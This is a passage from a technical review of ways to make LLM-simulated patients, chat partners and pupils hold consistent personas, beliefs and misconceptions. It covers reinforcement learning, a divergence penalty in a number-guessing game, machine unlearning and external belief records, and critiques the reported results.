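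The headline claim is that the method reduces inconsistency by more than 55%, which doesn't follow directly from these gains in consistency. The gains average 39%, and only the chat partner's exceeds 55%. The improvement is larger when measured as the drop in the share of inconsistent replies. For chat partners, that share fell from 0.381 to 0.019, a reduction of 95%. The reductions for students and patients were 97% and 72%. The headline figure therefore understates the reduction in inconsistency, though it overstates the average gain in consistency.

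The simulated patients still drifted after training, though less than before. Their consistency score fell from 0.95 in 10-message conversations to 0.88 in 60-message ones. Abdulhai and colleagues describe consistency after reinforcement learning as stable or improving as conversations get longer, but this isn't true of the patients.

The larger problem is that they compare the training methods only on the measure they used as the reward. The new conversations also used existing personas, so the results don't show how well the method works for new ones. Their Q&A measure would be a good independent check, particularly with questions about what the persona would do. They write that human ratings support the improvement but give no separate figures for it.

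The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rate other qualities in ten conversations per task. The trained patients scored 50% for coherence and 40% for adaptivity, compared with 90% and 75% for students. The researchers did not report these ratings for the original patients, so training may not have caused the low scores, but a patient that had learned to repeat the same complaint could score this way. The training did no general damage, since the model did about as well as the original on a test of following ordinary instructions.

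For a pupil who should learn, this reward conflicts with Do and colleagues'. Suppose the pupil has answered 134 to 264 - 138, and both judges work perfectly:

| Teacher | Pupil | Reward for selective revision | Reward for agreement with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains borrowing | "126. I borrowed a ten." | 1 | 0 |
| Explains borrowing | "134. I take the little number from the big one." | -1 | 1 |
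| "Try again" | "126. I borrowed a ten." | -½ | 0 |
| "Try again" | "134. I take the little number from the big one." | ½ | 1 |

It is reasonable to train Raphael to agree with his persona, because his designers don't want him to learn. Other simulated pupils are meant to learn from the lesson, and the same training would stop them from doing so.

### Penalising a changing secret

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its secret number in the guessing game, using 1,009 dialogues without contradictions. At each turn *t*, a side question gives the probabilities *P*ₜ of the ten candidates. Training minimises

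L = Σₜ [α D(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*_initial) + β L_CE]

The first term penalises any change from the probabilities at the first side question. The second, cross-entropy, trains the model to reproduce the side answers in the example dialogues. The weights α and β let the researchers test each term separately.

| Training | Drift rate | Games with any change | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
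| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Divergence penalty only | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

The penalty cut the drift rate by more than half, but the secret still changed in almost every game. The yes/no answers also contradicted each other as often as before. If the model had chosen a number and based its answers on it, both measures should have improved. It seems to have learned to answer the side question more consistently without connecting that answer to the rest of the game.

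Training with cross-entropy alone reduced contradictions far more than it reduced drift, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that it fails applies mainly to the drift rate. The percentages are consistent with only 21 games per version, but a drop from 21 games with contradictions to 3 is too large to be due to chance.

A model could avoid the penalty entirely by always naming the same position in the list. Baldelli and colleagues' test would catch this if it also checked the revealed secret against the earlier answers. The penalty would also need to change for a simulated learner, because it uses the first belief as the target for the whole conversation. After a good explanation, the target should change to the new belief.

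### Removing knowledge from the model

Yuan and colleagues' competence paradox rests on the claim that a model can't "unknow" something. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model forget what it knew. They used machine unlearning, which is further training that suppresses chosen knowledge and is meant to preserve the rest. From 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python, they chose 16 common topics for the model Mistral 7B to forget. For up to half of the questions on these topics, training moved probability from the correct answer to three plausible wrong ones. They kept 730 other questions on the same topics for testing.

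The original model answered about 85% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to around 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions for unlearning, and below 50% when they used 40% or more. Unlearning therefore gives a developer some control over how much a simulated novice knows, without relying on an instruction that the model might not follow.

Song and colleagues then retaught the model in two ways. The first was training on the correct answers to the forgotten questions. In the second, DeepSeek-V3.2 coached the model over several rounds by explaining its mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model was trained on the dialogue and the feedback, then tried the question again. Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, but less completely when the model had forgotten more.

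In the coached version, what the pupil learns changes its weights, so the lesson could still have an effect after the software deletes the transcript. Few simulators have this kind of state. It takes a lot of storage and compute, because every pupil needs its own copy of the trained weights and further training during the lesson.

Forgetting also isn't the same as having a misconception. Spreading probability over three wrong answers produces a pupil who is often wrong, but whose errors need not follow one procedure. A pupil who had forgotten borrowing in this way might answer 264 - 138 with 134, 136 or 130. Multiple-choice accuracy can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed in that format. Asking the model to write or repair a short program would be a better test, if no other model edits the reply. In the coached version, DeepSeek rewrote the pupil's replies to improve their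 grammar and tone, which could restore some of the competence unlearning had removed.

### Keeping the belief in an external record

An external record can hold a misconception and change it during a lesson without further training. If *b* is the record, *m* the teacher's message and *h* the conversation, each turn has two steps:

*b*ₜ = U(*b*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ),  *y*ₜ ~ S(· | *b*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

The updater U revises the record, and the simulator S then writes the reply *y*. Ambati and colleagues' simulated student works roughly like this. For the subtracting pupil, a more detailed version could handle the turn in which the teacher explains borrowing as follows:

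1. The record contains the entry "When the top digit is smaller, swap the digits."
2. The teacher says that one of the six tens in 264 can become ten ones. The updater decides that this addresses the entry. It would have left the entry alone after "line up the columns".
3. The software decides whether the pupil understands. If the developer wants 60% of pupils to understand this explanation, it makes a random draw with that probability. Here the pupil understands.
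4. The entry becomes "When the top digit is smaller, turn one ten into ten ones."
5. A short program applies the new procedure to 264 - 138 and gets 126.
6. The language model receives the record, the conversation and the number, and writes: "So the 4 turns into 14? Then it's 126."
7. The software checks that the reply contains 126 and asks for another one if it doesn't.

If the teacher now asks for 325 - 74, the program gives 251. It would give 351 if the draw in step 3 had gone the other way. Step 3 avoids the perfect pupil in Do and colleagues' examples and gives the developer a rate to compare with that of real children.

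This record is a state in this report's sense if the replies depend on it. A developer can test that by changing the entry back to swapping digits without changing the transcript. The pupil's numerical answer won't be enough evidence, because the program supplies it. The teacher should ask something the program doesn't calculate, such as whether another child who answered 134 was right. If the pupil now defends 134, the record is influencing the reply. If the pupil explains borrowing, the reply is following the transcript or the model's own knowledge instead.

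The updater then becomes the weak point, because a mistaken update stays in the record even though a slip in one reply may disappear. Raphael averaged about 38 replies per conversation. If the updater wrongly removed a misconception on 1% of turns, the chance of at least one such mistake in a conversation of that length would be 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32%. Ambati and colleagues found no errors in 40 cases, but that doesn't rule out an error rate of 7%, which would raise the chance to 94%. A developer would need to test the updater on several hundred irrelevant messages to establish that its error rate is low enough for long lessons.

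Those messages should also be less tidy than the ones in the published test. Teachers mix praise with explanations, and some explain things wrongly. A teacher may also spread an explanation over several messages, for example by asking how many ones there are in a ten, then whether the pupil could use one of the tens, and finally what 14 - 8 is. None of these questions addresses the misconception on its own, so an updater that processes each message separately could miss the whole lesson.
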